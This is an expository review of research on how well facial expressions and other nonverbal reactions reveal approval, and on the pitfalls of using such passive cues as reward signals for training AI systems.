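# How well nonverbal reactions reveal approval and disapproval, and how this differs from person to person

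## What a nonverbal reaction is and how it could become a reward signal

A nonverbal reaction is a movement of the face, head or body in response to something that just happened, such as a smile at a joke, a frown at a bill or a nod of agreement. It is an *evaluative reaction* if it carries information about whether the person liked the event. People can react this way without an audience, for example by scowling at a robot vacuum stuck under the sofa. A reaction is a *passive cue* if the person did not make it to instruct or rate a system. A machine with a camera could in principle learn from passive cues.

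Interest in passive cues comes from how developers train AI systems. Chatbots learn partly from human feedback. People rate or compare answers, developers use those judgments to train a *reward model*, which scores outputs by how much people want them, and further training pushes the chatbot towards outputs with high scores. Outside paid annotation work, ratings are scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined usage logs from 372 developers at Google and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns of conversation with a coding assistant, or 0.6%. The paper attributes this to motivation, since people at work do not want to stop and rate a tool. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), which describes a reward model trained on readers' mouse movements and gaze, cites a figure of 1–3% for the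 share of users who give such ratings, along with earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for feedback lower satisfaction.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to estimate reward from the faces of people watching a simulated taxi. Their main argument for using reactions is that people have them anyway, so this feedback requires no extra effort from the user. But they expect a minute of reactions to contain less information than a minute of deliberate teaching, and to be harder to interpret.

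Implicit feedback is abundant, but *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two faults in it as training data. It contains no definite negative examples, and it suffers from selection bias. Both faults readily apply to facial expressions. A user who does not smile may have disliked the answer, or may not be someone who smiles at a screen. The events that do cause a facial reaction are probably not a representative sample of all the events a reward model has to score.

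### From the event to the reward update

Six steps lead from something a machine does to a change in how it behaves.

1. An event occurs. An assistant displays an answer, or a robot drops a cup.
2. The person evaluates it, and feels pleased, annoyed, amused or nothing much.
3. The face or head moves, or it does not.
4. A camera or an electrode turns the movement into numbers.
5. A *reaction mapping*, which is a function that developers have fitted to earlier recordings, converts the numbers into an estimate of liking or reward.
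6. The training procedure uses that estimate to adjust the reward model or the machine's behaviour.

Information can be lost at any of these steps, and a better tool at a later step cannot recover it. If a person's face does not show a feeling, for example, even the best face tracker cannot detect it.

Even a clear reaction must be matched to the right event. Cui and colleagues point out that people react after a variable delay and sometimes in anticipation, so a frown may be a response to the last action, the one before it, or one the person expects. It may also be a response to something unrelated, such as a noise in the corridor. Some spontaneous movements last less than half a second, which makes them easy to miss.

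### Liking, emotion and considered preference

The felt evaluation in the second step can be a momentary emotion, a liking for the reply, or a considered preference. Suppose a structural engineer asks a chatbot why footbridges sway when crowds cross them, and it replies with a very funny story about marching soldiers that includes a wrong explanation. She laughs, and her amusement is a momentary emotion. She also likes the reply, since she enjoyed reading it and would happily read another. But she knows the explanation is wrong, so her considered preference is for a duller, correct reply, which is what she would pick if someone asked her which reply the chatbot ought to have given.

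A camera would have caught the laugh. A system that took it as reward would learn to tell more stories about soldiers.

A reader who knows less about bridges might never form the corrective judgment. Nam and colleagues warn that any feedback based on users' perceptions can have this problem, since a user may be satisfied with a plausible but subtly wrong answer and frustrated by a correct one they do not understand. In work on text, *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) treats dissatisfaction as a reaction to an answer that seems to miss the user's intent, preferences or needs, rather than as negative sentiment alone.

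Designers therefore have to decide what their reward should represent. Amusement may be most of what matters for a service that recommends comedy clips, but it is nearly irrelevant when someone asks about a drug dose.

### Recording a face

Psychologists describe facial movement with the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks visible movement into *action units*, each of which corresponds to the contraction of one muscle or a small group of muscles. AU12 is the pulling up of the lip corners by the zygomaticus major, the cheek muscle used in smiling. AU4 is the lowering of the brows, chiefly by the corrugator supercilii, the muscle used in frowning. The codes describe the movement, not whether it expresses anything. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the evidence on faces and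 emotion, reports that human coders approach an inter-rater reliability of .80 on individual units after many weeks of training. Coding video frame by frame is so slow that hand-coding the large collections of everyday images would take decades.

Software does the same job in real time. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit that runs on an ordinary webcam feed. The toolkit first finds the face in the image and aligns it. One network then locates landmarks, such as points around the eyes, while another extracts more general features of the face. The toolkit combines the two outputs and passes them to separate modules for action units, gaze direction and emotion. Since some facial muscles tend to move together, the action-unit module links units with similar features and revises its estimate of each using the others.

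Barrett and colleagues report that automatic coding agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit, frontal faces, but that accuracy fell below 83% in a 2017 contest on less constrained images. The tools have improved since, but Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026) say in *OpenAHBU* that developers have trained most toolkits on only one or a few datasets, which limits how well they work on new faces and in new places. Their own toolkit combines many datasets.

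Such software outputs two kinds of number. An action unit is scored as present or absent, or from 0 to 5 for intensity, and describes what the face did. *Valence*, the pleasantness of a state, is usually scored from −1 to 1 and is an inference about what the person feels. The meaning of an inferred number depends on the labels in the training data. For instance, the pain estimators that Wu and colleagues describe predict the pain that observers perceive in a face, which may differ from the pain the person feels.

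Facial electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to measure the electrical activity of contracting muscles, and it can register contractions too faint to see. *A Minimal Setup for Spontaneous Smile Quantification Applicable for Valence Detection* (Nascimben and Ramsøy, 2020) describes a way to measure smiling from recordings made with only two electrodes on one cheek, the lower one a centimetre above the corner of the mouth. The procedure takes the three seconds before each video as a baseline and counts the muscle as active whenever the signal rises more than three standard deviations above the baseline average. It discards bursts shorter than 125 milliseconds and adds up the rest as time spent smiling.

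*Crosstalk in Facial EMG and Its Reduction Using ICA* summarises the support for the usual reading of the two muscles, which is that cheek activity rises and brow activity falls as people rate their experience as more pleasant. The brow seems to track pleasantness more consistently than the cheek does. *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device* reports an inverse linear relation between brow activity and pleasantness but a V-shaped one for the cheek, with activity rising towards both the pleasant and the unpleasant end. A strong cheek reading could therefore come from a wince. A frown doesn't always have a single meaning either. *Corrugator activity reflects integrated simulation and multifaceted evaluation when processing affective language*, a study of people reading about the emotions of morally good and bad characters, attributes the brow's response to several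 evaluations at once.

Few users will wear electrodes while they chat with an assistant. The electrodes can irritate the skin, people tolerate only a few on the face, and Barrett and colleagues found no EMG study of natural facial movement outside the laboratory. EMG is mainly useful here for checking what cameras miss.

### Working back from the reaction

Psychologists call the step from a face to a feeling a *reverse inference*. The feeling comes first and helps to cause the movement, but the observer has only the movement and must work back. If x is the reaction, the process that generates it has the form

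P(x | event, person, setting, hidden reward)

which reads: the probability of reaction x, given what happened, who is watching, under what circumstances, and how good the event is by that person's own lights. The reward is hidden because no instrument measures it directly. Cui and colleagues write the same idea as an *observation function*, which gives the probability of a reaction from the machine's actions and the observer's reward function; they count human and environmental influences as part of the machine's surroundings. Giving the person and the setting terms of their own makes it easier to see how much besides the reward can move a face.

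A decoder needs the probability the other way round, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(reward | x, event, person, setting) ∝ P(x | event, person, setting, reward) × P(reward | event, person, setting)

The last factor is the expectation before seeing any reaction. The factor before it is how likely the person is to react this way to an answer of a given quality. If a person is exactly as likely to smile at a bad answer as at a good one, a smile doesn't change the estimate. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, so this could happen.

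### Reliability and specificity

How useful a reaction is as evidence of a feeling depends on two rates. *Reliability*, or the true positive rate, is how often the movement occurs when the feeling is present. *Specificity*, or the true negative rate, is how often the movement is absent when the feeling is absent. Either rate can be high while the other is low. The counts below are for an invented example, in which a woman reads 200 answers and likes half of them.

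| | Smiled | Did not smile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked the answer | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Disliked the answer | 2 | 98 | 100 |

Her smile has a reliability of 20% and a specificity of 98%. Of her 22 smiles, 20 followed an answer she liked, but she doesn't smile at most of the answers she likes. A polite man might smile at 90 of the 100 answers he likes and at 70 of the 100 he dislikes. His smile would have a reliability of 90% and a specificity of 30%, and only 56% of his smiles would follow an answer he likes, which is barely better than chance.

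How reliably a smile indicates approval also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of answers the woman likes. Suppose she reads 1,000 answers from a poor assistant and likes only 50. If she smiles at the same rates as before, she smiles at 10 of those 50 and at 19 of the other 950, so about two thirds of her smiles now follow answers she disliked.

Barrett and colleagues count a reliability of 70–90% as strong evidence for a link between a face and an emotion, 40–69% as moderate and 20–39% as weak. A two-row table can't show whether a smile meets their standard for specificity, because a smile specific to liking must be absent in dislike and also in embarrassment, politeness and every other state unrelated to the answer.

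### Measuring accuracy

To score a decoder, researchers need to know what the person really felt, so they mostly ask. Barrett and colleagues stress that no bodily measurement yet identifies an emotion independently of human judgment, so "accuracy" in this field usually means agreement with a self-report.

Percent correct is easy to understand but also easy to misread, because the score from guessing depends on how common each outcome is. With two equally common outcomes, guessing gives 50%. In the 824 chatbot messages that Saito and colleagues studied, 17.8% followed an answer that the user had reported as dissatisfying. A program that labelled every user satisfied would therefore be right 82% of the time without identifying any dissatisfied users. For this reason, they used a measure suited to rare cases, the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random guessing scores 17.8%. Their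 best methods using the users' messages scored about 33%.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is another way to avoid the problem of unequal outcomes. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the decoder's threshold moves from strict to lax. The AUC is the probability that the decoder scores a randomly chosen liked item higher than a randomly chosen disliked one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. When the score is only whether the person smiled, the AUC is 0.59 for the woman in the table and 0.60 for the polite man, so their smiles are almost equally useful for telling good answers from bad even though their faces are very different.

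When people rate on a scale, researchers report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. A *within-person* correlation compares one person's reactions to different items, which is what a system needs to tell which answer a user liked better. A *between-person* correlation compares different people, and may show only that cheerful people smile more. Averaging also inflates correlations. Nascimben and Ramsøy used recordings of 32 people watching 40 music videos. When they averaged each video over all viewers, time spent smiling correlated .48 with rated pleasantness and .34 with liking. Across the 1,280 single viewings, the correlations were .11 and .10. The gap between pleasantness and liking in the averaged data fits the distinction between an emotion and a liking, but 40 videos are too few to support a firm conclusion, and smiling correlated more strongly with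 viewers' sense of control, at .56, than with either.

The usual measure for comparing rankings is Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs of items that the decoder puts in the right order, minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and random ones average 0. Suppose a user prefers answer A to B and B to C, and the decoder returns B, A, C. Two of the three pairs are right and one is wrong, so tau is 1/3. With only three items, a random ranking is perfect one time in six, so a single viewer's score proves very little. Cui and colleagues had their decoder rank three kinds of event and compared scores across all their viewers with the chance value of 0.

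## How closely the face follows what a person feels

*Coherence* is how closely a person's facial movements track the feelings they report. Theories of emotion commonly assume that an emotion makes feeling, face and body change together. In *The tie that binds?*, Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005) called the evidence for this assumption surprisingly limited. Researchers have measured coherence many times since, but they still disagree about whether the link is strong or weak, even when interpreting the same numbers.

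### The basic-emotion view and its critics

Much of this research tests Paul Ekman's *basic-emotion view*, which holds that a few emotions evolved together with typical facial expressions that communicate them. Researchers have mostly studied six: happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The typical expression of happiness is the *Duchenne smile*, in which the lip corners (AU12) and cheeks (AU6) rise, wrinkling the skin beside the eyes. In the typical expression of anger, the brows come down and the eyelids and lips tighten.

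Supporters of the view allow for variation. If an angry man smiles, they attribute the smile to something separate from his anger, such as deliberate suppression or a *display rule*, a social norm about which feelings to show, to whom and how strongly. But Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) explain in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* that the view still requires people to scowl often enough when angry, and rarely enough otherwise, for an observer to infer anger from a scowl.

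Barrett and colleagues argue that the evidence falls well short of showing that the face reliably reveals what a person feels. They accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that people scowl in about 25% of angry episodes on average. The rest of the time they may cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. They also scowl when they are not angry, such as when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

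Strong feelings can leave the face almost unchanged. Barrett and colleagues cite two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, in which only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners produced a Duchenne smile. Whether a winner was interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than reported happiness did. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) describes an experiment on surprise in which people left a laboratory expecting a corridor and walked into a room with green walls and a red office chair. Only 5% showed the full expression, with wide eyes, raised eyebrows and an open mouth, and another 17% showed the eyes and eyebrows alone. Participants overestimated how surprised they had looked.

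The critics also explain variation differently. They think people fit their facial movements to the situation, so someone trying to get past an obstacle might express anger by scowling on one occasion and laughing on another. If the basic-emotion view is right, a developer building a reaction mapping can start from a fixed code and correct for politeness and suppression. But if the critics are right, a scowl has no default meaning, and a decoder can't interpret the face at all without information about the situation.

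Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner take a position between these. They accept that faces do not match the six emotions one to one, but maintain that facial expressions are meaningful. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they propose studying the face together with the voice, the head and the rest of the body, which could help identify expressions such as an embarrassed smile.

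### The 2021 meta-analysis

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled the studies that had measured both an emotion and its predicted expression. They obtained three averages, each measuring something different.

The lowest figure, .13, is a rate of co-occurrence, meaning that people in one of the six emotional states showed the complete predicted expression about 13% of the time. It comes only from studies that coded faces with the Facial Action Coding System. The average rose to .23 when Durán and Fernández-Dols also counted partial expressions, such as lowered brows without tight lips, and included studies that used other coding systems.

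The third average, .30, is the correlation between the intensity of the emotion people reported and the intensity of the predicted expression. People who reported stronger feelings tended to show stronger expressions, and differences in reported feeling account for about 9% (.30 squared) of the differences in expression. The rest comes from other influences on the face or the rating, including measurement error. Both co-occurrence and correlation were highest for disgust and lowest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

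The co-occurrence rates measure how reliably an expression accompanies an emotion, but not how specific it is to that emotion. Suppose people show a full smile in 13 of every 100 happy moments and in 1 of every 100 unhappy ones. If the two kinds of moment are equally common, 13 of every 14 smiles come from a happy person, so a smile is strong evidence of happiness, though a rare one. If people also smile in 10 of every 100 unhappy moments, only 13 of every 23 smiles come from a happy person. Nobody can say which case is closer to the truth, because most studies do not report how often the expression appears without the emotion, as Barrett and colleagues found when they reviewed an earlier version of the meta-analysis. Counting partial expressions probably makes this problem worse. A lowered brow alone is more common than the full expression in angry people, but it is also more common in people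 who are just concentrating.

### The 2023 reply

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. By their calculation, the association is up to one and a half times as strong as the average effect in social psychology, and stronger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses had found in social and personality psychology. They also argue that the association would have been larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had included within-person designs and studies of amusement in their main analyses of happiness.

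Both sides can be right about the size of the association because they judge it by different standards. Many effects in social psychology are small, and a correlation of .30 is good evidence that feelings and faces are connected. A researcher who compared a thousand people who loved a film with a thousand who hated it would very probably find a difference in their average smiles. But a decoder often has only one face at one moment to go on, and would often guess wrong with a correlation of .30. "Reliably" can mean that a pattern appears in study after study, or that an observer can rely on a single instance of it. The data support the first meaning much better than the second.

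The objection about amusement applies especially to positive reactions. According to Tcherkassof and Dupré, amusement is the only positive emotion with a fairly strong link to smiling in experiments. People often smile or laugh at jokes, but few show the expected smile when they are happy for other reasons. A meta-analysis that includes amusement will therefore find higher coherence for happiness. That result is more reassuring for someone measuring whether a comedy is funny than for someone judging whether an engineer approved of an explanation of swaying footbridges. Faces reveal amusement better than other positive feelings, and amusement is what led the engineer to laugh at a wrong answer.

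Tcherkassof and Dupré reject the explanation that the averages are low because laboratory emotions are weak, and some of the studies they review do use strong stimuli. When people with a spider phobia faced a live tarantula, only about a third showed any component of the predicted fear expression. For anger, at most 35% of participants frowned or tightened their eyelids or lips. In their own study of 232 videos of spontaneous reactions, Tcherkassof and Dupré again found only weak consistency between what people said they felt and what their faces showed.

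### Comparing people and comparing moments

The other exclusion, of within-person designs, matters for any system that learns from one user. Ruch (2005), in *Will the real relationship between facial expression and affective experience please stand up*, a reprint of a 1995 study of exhilaration, proposed that the correlation between face and feeling depends on the correlational design that researchers use to compute it. A simple model with invented numbers shows why within-person correlations tend to be higher:

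reported feeling = actual feeling + habit of rating

smiling = actual feeling + habit of smiling + momentary noise

Suppose a group of people watch the same clip, and their actual enjoyment has a variance of 1. Their rating habits add a variance of 1 to their reports, since some people give high marks to everything. Their smiling habits add a variance of 4 to their smiling, since some people smile at almost anything and others hardly smile at all, and noise adds another 1. If all these are independent, the reports have a variance of 2 and the smiling has a variance of 6, so the between-person correlation of reports with smiling is 1/√(2 × 6), or about .29.

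Now suppose one of these people watches many clips, and her enjoyment varies from clip to clip as much as it varied across the group. Her habits of rating and smiling stay the same, so they do not affect the correlation. Her reports have a variance of 1 and her smiling has a variance of 2, which gives a within-person correlation of 1/√(1 × 2), or about .71. The link between enjoyment and smiling is the same in both calculations.

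An average correlation of .30 between people is therefore compatible with a much closer link within each person, but it does not prove that there is one. A within-person correlation also shrinks if the person feels nearly the same about everything she sees. If the variance of her enjoyment falls from 1 to 0.1 while the variance of the noise stays at 1, the correlation drops from .71 to .30. Experimenters often pick very different stimuli, such as a comedy sketch and a funeral scene. Someone reading two competent answers to an income tax question is unlikely to feel such a large difference between them.

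Some of the highest within-person correlations come from sport. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions in competitive tennis* reports a within-person correlation of .58 between the intensity of positive feelings and of positive expressions after points players won, and of .64 between negative feelings and negative expressions after points they lost. The odds that players identified an expression after a won point roughly doubled with each one-unit rise in the intensity of feeling. The increase was almost as large when the study counted only expressions that two coders both identified, so it does not depend on players judging their own faces.

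*Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* measured 148 people's responses to emotional videos and found between-person correlations of .43 for joy and .28 for anxiety. These correlations differ from the tennis figures in the direction the model predicts, but the studies differ in much more than their design. For example, the tennis players were competing against an opponent and could lose the match.

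Milder events can produce hardly any visible response. In *Facial Expressions and Self-Reported Emotions When Viewing Nature Images*, Franěk, Petružálek and Šefara (2022) showed 51 Czech undergraduates 20 landscapes for 15 seconds each while software analysed their faces. Half the pictures were professional photographs of mountains, lakes and coasts, and the other half were snapshots of ordinary Czech countryside and forest. The students reported clearly different feelings about the two kinds of picture, but their facial expressions did not differ. The researchers suggest that students may have rated the famous kind of scenery highly because everyone agrees that it is beautiful. Alternatively, the students may have sincerely preferred it, but pleasant pictures may not make people smile. The facial data don't show which explanation is correct, which is a problem for every study that uses self-report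 as its standard of truth.

Research on *MetaTutor*, software that helps students manage their own learning, also suggests that the face matches feelings more closely when they are stronger. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* describes a comparison of students' reported emotions with the output of face-reading software. The two agreed 75.6% of the time after the researchers grouped similar emotions, but agreement was 84% for happiness and only 7% for surprise. Agreement was more than 10% higher for emotions that students rated 5, at the high end of the scale, than for those they rated 3 or 4.

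Some of the apparent mismatch between face and feeling may also come from the recording. In *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, self-reported pleasantness correlated .46 with the software's estimate in one group of participants and .87 in another. The lower figure had a confidence interval from .14 to .69, so neither number should count as a general estimate of how closely the face follows feeling. But such a wide range is a reason not to assume that every feeling the camera misses was absent from the face.

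### Smiles of frustration

In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) used a web form to frustrate 27 graduate students, who were told they were testing how easy it was to use. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, and a message said that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes, a figure the researchers had made up. The form rejected the date for being in the wrong format, though it hadn't specified the right one. Then it required students to write at least 500 characters about themselves. Finally, it showed them almost illegible CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and rejected whatever they typed.

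A recorded voice then asked the students to look at the camera and explain why they had been so slow. Close to 90% of them smiled while they were, by their own report, significantly frustrated.

The students were alone in the room, so they were not smiling to please anyone present. Hoque and colleagues suggest that they may have been smiling to cope, or out of politeness towards an imagined listener. They cite Alan Fridlund's finding that people watching a video alone smile more if they believe a friend is watching it elsewhere. Since the students were speaking to a camera, their smiles may have been partly conversational. But the researchers also collected 20 clips of students smiling at the form while they were still filling it in.

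They compared those 20 clips with 14 of students smiling at a video of a laughing baby. Ten people watched all the clips without sound and labelled 69% correctly, recognising most of the delighted smiles but only about half of the frustrated ones. Software that followed the strength of each smile over time was right 92% of the time, and the researchers noticed that some delighted smiles built up gradually. But the software could have learned partly from the length of the clips, which depended on what the students were watching. Delighted clips lasted almost 14 seconds on average and frustrated ones about 7.5, and the best classifier received the shorter clips with zeros added to the end. The result shows that timing is worth studying, but 34 clips are weak evidence that software can tell the two kinds of smile apart in everyday use.

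A smile that raises the cheeks, called a Duchenne smile, does not prove that a person is happy either, though psychologists long treated it as a sign of authentic happiness. People can make one deliberately, and Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that it often signals submission or affiliation. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* (Perusquía-Hernández, Ayabe-Kanamura and Suzuki, 2019) reviews some research suggesting that raised cheeks may simply indicate a stronger smile. Hoque and colleagues mention a study in which preschool children showed more Duchenne smiles after failing than after succeeding.

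### Furrowed brows

People furrow their brows when they concentrate or feel confused, not only when they disapprove. Both sides of the basic-emotion dispute accept this. Basic-emotion theorists attribute the furrowed brow of concentration to processes separate from emotion, while their critics see it as further evidence that the expression's meaning depends on the situation.

Mistaking one emotion for another would sometimes do little harm to a reward model. In a 1983 experiment that Barrett and colleagues discuss, researchers gave babies a cookie and then put it out of reach. The babies scowled when they lost it, and the researchers took this for anger. Members of the same team later concluded that such movements accompany unpleasantness and distress in general. A model that only predicts whether someone liked an event doesn't have to distinguish anger from distress, because both suggest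 the person disliked it.

Mistaking concentration for displeasure is much more serious. Suppose a student asks two assistants why the square root of 2 is irrational. One gives a careful proof, and she frowns for half a minute as she works through it. The other gives a casual comparison to slicing a pizza, which she reads with a blank face and finds useless. A system that treats frowns as disapproval would score the pizza comparison higher, and it would make this kind of mistake most often with answers that require thought.

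A frown of confusion is even harder to interpret, because it may mean that the answer is badly written or that the subject is difficult. Barrett and colleagues give an extreme example of overinterpretation. Researchers saw 20-week fetuses knit their brows on ultrasound and described this as an expression of distress, although the mothers were resting and the scan was unlikely to distress a fetus.

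### Posed expressions

Posed faces make the link between expression and feeling look much closer than it is. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, report that two thirds of studies of face perception in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 used images from just four collections, most of them posed. For some of these collections, photographers told people which muscles to move, such as wrinkling the nose, parting the lips and pulling down the lower lip to pose disgust.

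A person who follows such instructions may not feel disgusted. If viewers label the photograph "disgust", they agree about what disgust looks like but have not detected anyone's disgust. Dawel and colleagues argue that researchers have often mistaken this agreement for accuracy. To measure accuracy, a study needs faces of people who were really feeling something, along with evidence of what they felt.

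Deliberate and spontaneous movements also rely on partly separate neural pathways. Some patients with brain damage can smile on request but do not smile spontaneously at a pleasant event, and others have the opposite problem. In healthy people the two pathways usually work together. Perusquía-Hernández and colleagues recorded both kinds of smile with electrodes and found that they differed in size, onset time and how fast they began and ended. Their software separated posed from spontaneous smiles with 94% accuracy, while untrained observers did poorly. Identifying a smile as spontaneous does not establish approval, however, since a student may smile spontaneously at a broken web form.

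People who pose an emotion may also be acting out a shared stereotype. Barrett and colleagues compared studies of posed expressions with studies of real emotional episodes. Participants who heard a short prompt, such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it", produced the predicted expressions much more consistently than people in real episodes did. More detailed prompts seem to weaken the stereotype. Le Mau and colleagues analysed 604 photographs of professional actors playing specific scenes, such as a biker leaving a bar just as someone backs a Porsche into his Harley. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had predicted expressions that were even moderately reliable and specific.

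Hoque and colleagues compared how well software recognizes acted and real reactions. Before the web-form experiment, they had asked 15 office workers to describe a frustrating experience and encouraged them to show their frustration. Close to 90% of the workers did not smile, whereas nearly all of the students smiled when they were really frustrated. The researchers trained classifiers on each set of recordings, using both face and voice, to distinguish frustration, delight and a neutral state. The best classifier was right 88% of the time on the acted clips and 48% of the time on the natural ones, where always choosing the most common state would have scored 38%. The two groups did different tasks, so acting may not explain the whole gap. But a developer who had seen only the acted clips could reasonably have concluded that a smile rules out frustration, and would then have misread those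 students.

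## Why people show less when they watch alone

People who watch something alone tend to smile and laugh much less than people in company, even when they say they enjoyed it just as much. Psychologists call it an *audience effect* when the real or imagined presence of others changes what a person shows. Psychologists have nevertheless often treated solitary expressions, such as the smiles of the students who were alone with a broken web form, as the purest expressions of emotion, because a person alone has little reason to be polite. If they are right, a laptop camera should record the most honest reactions.

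### Fridlund's experiment

Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, looked for audience effects in people who were physically alone. He had 64 students, half of them women, watch a 13-minute videotape of babies, a dog playing with a flower, sea otters and a Steve Martin comedy sketch. Sixteen of the students came to the laboratory alone and watched alone. The other 48 each brought a friend of the same sex, and Fridlund divided them equally among three conditions:

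- The student watched alone, believing that the friend was down the hall taking psychological tests.
- The student watched alone, believing that the friend was watching the same tape in another room.
- The student watched beside the friend, and neither was supposed to talk or look at the other.

The absent friends did not really take tests or watch the tape elsewhere. Fridlund told them about the deception, and they could follow the experiment from the control room.

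Electrodes over both cheeks measured smiling, and others over the left brow measured frowning. To keep the students from thinking about their expressions, Fridlund told them that these electrodes recorded brain waves, and he added dummy electrodes to the head and hand. Afterwards the students marked on a line from 0 to 100 how happy they had felt during the tape. The table gives the average for each condition.

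| Viewing condition | Left cheek | Right cheek | Left brow | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came alone | 1.198 | 1.327 | 0.667 | 58.1 |
| Friend "taking tests" | 1.283 | 1.315 | 0.834 | 60.8 |
| Friend "watching elsewhere" | 1.441 | 1.433 | 0.772 | 53.6 |
| Friend in the next seat | 1.453 | 1.444 | 0.658 | 65.4 |

The muscle readings are on a logarithmic scale, which makes the differences look small. Activity in the left cheek was about 15 microvolts in students who came alone and about 27 in those beside a friend. Fridlund interpreted the first two levels as weak but visible smiling and the last two as moderate to strong smiling.

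Students smiled almost as much when they believed a friend was watching elsewhere as when the friend sat next to them. Those who believed a friend was watching elsewhere were alone and reported the lowest average happiness of the four groups, though the differences in happiness were not statistically significant. Brow activity did not rise in the same way, so the students were not simply tensing their faces.

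The evidence is weaker for differences between neighboring conditions. Students whose friends were supposedly taking tests had slightly less activity in the right cheek than those who came alone, and Fridlund was cautious about how this condition differed from the ones on either side. The evidence is clearer that sharing the tape with a friend, or believing they were, made students smile more than watching it with no friend involved.

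### Messages or signs of feeling

Fridlund concluded that facial expressions are messages to an audience, and that people who are alone often address someone they imagine. Friends normally exchange smiles when they enjoy something together, so he guessed that students who thought a friend was watching the same thing elsewhere pictured the friend and smiled at them. In support, he pointed out that people also talk to pets, houseplants and golf balls.

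Ekman's rival view is that feelings drive expressions, and that people modify their expressions in company to follow display rules, the social norms about which emotions to show. On this view, people who are alone have less reason to exaggerate or hide what they feel, so their smiles should match their happiness more closely.

Fridlund described his experiment to 24 undergraduates and five graduate students who studied faces and emotion, and asked them to predict the results. Both groups expected happiness to rise with smiling, and both underestimated the effect of a friend in another room. The graduate students' predictions implied a correlation between smiling and happiness of .94 for people who came alone and −.02 for people sitting beside a friend. In the actual data, happiness did not significantly predict smiling in any condition, though it came closest for students sitting beside a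 friend.

This result is weaker evidence against the rival view than it seems. Fridlund compared different people, each of whom gave a single happiness rating for 13 minutes of tape, and such a comparison can hide a close link between happiness and smiling within each person. He also accepted that emotion could have contributed equally to smiling in all four conditions, since the groups reported similar happiness.

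A better test compares one person's reactions to many items. In *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*, Mitschke, Ziereis and colleagues (2025) played short jokes to 40 people who listened alone with electrodes on their faces. The funnier listeners found a joke, the more smiling activity followed it, with an especially large increase for jokes they gave the top rating. A second experiment with 40 people found the same pattern. So amusement, at least, does seem to move people's faces when they are alone.

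A defender of Fridlund's view could reply that a funnier joke makes a listener more likely to imagine telling it to someone. But this reply fits any result, since nobody can rule out an imaginary audience. Fridlund acknowledged the problem and answered that researchers can still test the theory by making situations more or less social, even if no situation is entirely free of an audience.

Hess, Banse and Kappas (1995), in *The Intensity of Facial Expression is Determined by Underlying Affective State and Social Situation*, tested both views together. They varied how strong an emotion the material provoked, how social the situation was, and the person's relationship to the audience. Neither the emotion nor the social situation was enough to predict how strongly people expressed themselves, and all three factors interacted. A developer therefore can't correct for a friend's presence by subtracting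 a fixed amount of smiling. The right correction depends on who the friend is and how strongly the person feels, which is part of what the developer wants to find out.

The two views also imply different things about a blank face. If expressions reveal feelings, someone who reads an answer without smiling probably didn't enjoy it much, but if expressions are messages, the reader may have been delighted and had nobody to show it to.

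How much people show also depends on what they are looking at. Fridlund describes an unpublished 1979 dissertation by Sonia Ancoli in which people sat alone and watched a monkey playing, a dog playing and an ocean scene. They rated themselves equally happy watching all three, but they smiled at the animals and hardly at all at the ocean. This could also be why the Czech students who looked at beautiful landscapes kept still faces. Much of what an assistant writes, such as an explanation of compound interest, is more like the ocean scene than the animals, so people may like it without smiling.

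### More smiles for the same cartoon

Young children smile and laugh much less when they watch alone. In *Social Facilitation of Laughter and Smiles in Preschool Children*, Addyman, Fogelquist and colleagues (2018) showed cartoons to 20 children aged two and a half to four. Each child watched one cartoon alone, one with another child and one in a group of six or eight. On average, the children smiled about 4 times alone, 11.4 times in pairs and 11.9 times in groups, and laughed 0.9, 7.6 and 8.2 times respectively. More than half did not laugh at all when alone.

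A single companion therefore increased laughter almost as much as a larger group did. The children then rated each cartoon by choosing a happy, neutral or sad face, and their ratings were unrelated to how many children had been watching. A three-point scale is a crude measure of a three-year-old's opinion, so it could have missed small differences in enjoyment. But only a large difference could explain an eightfold increase in laughter.

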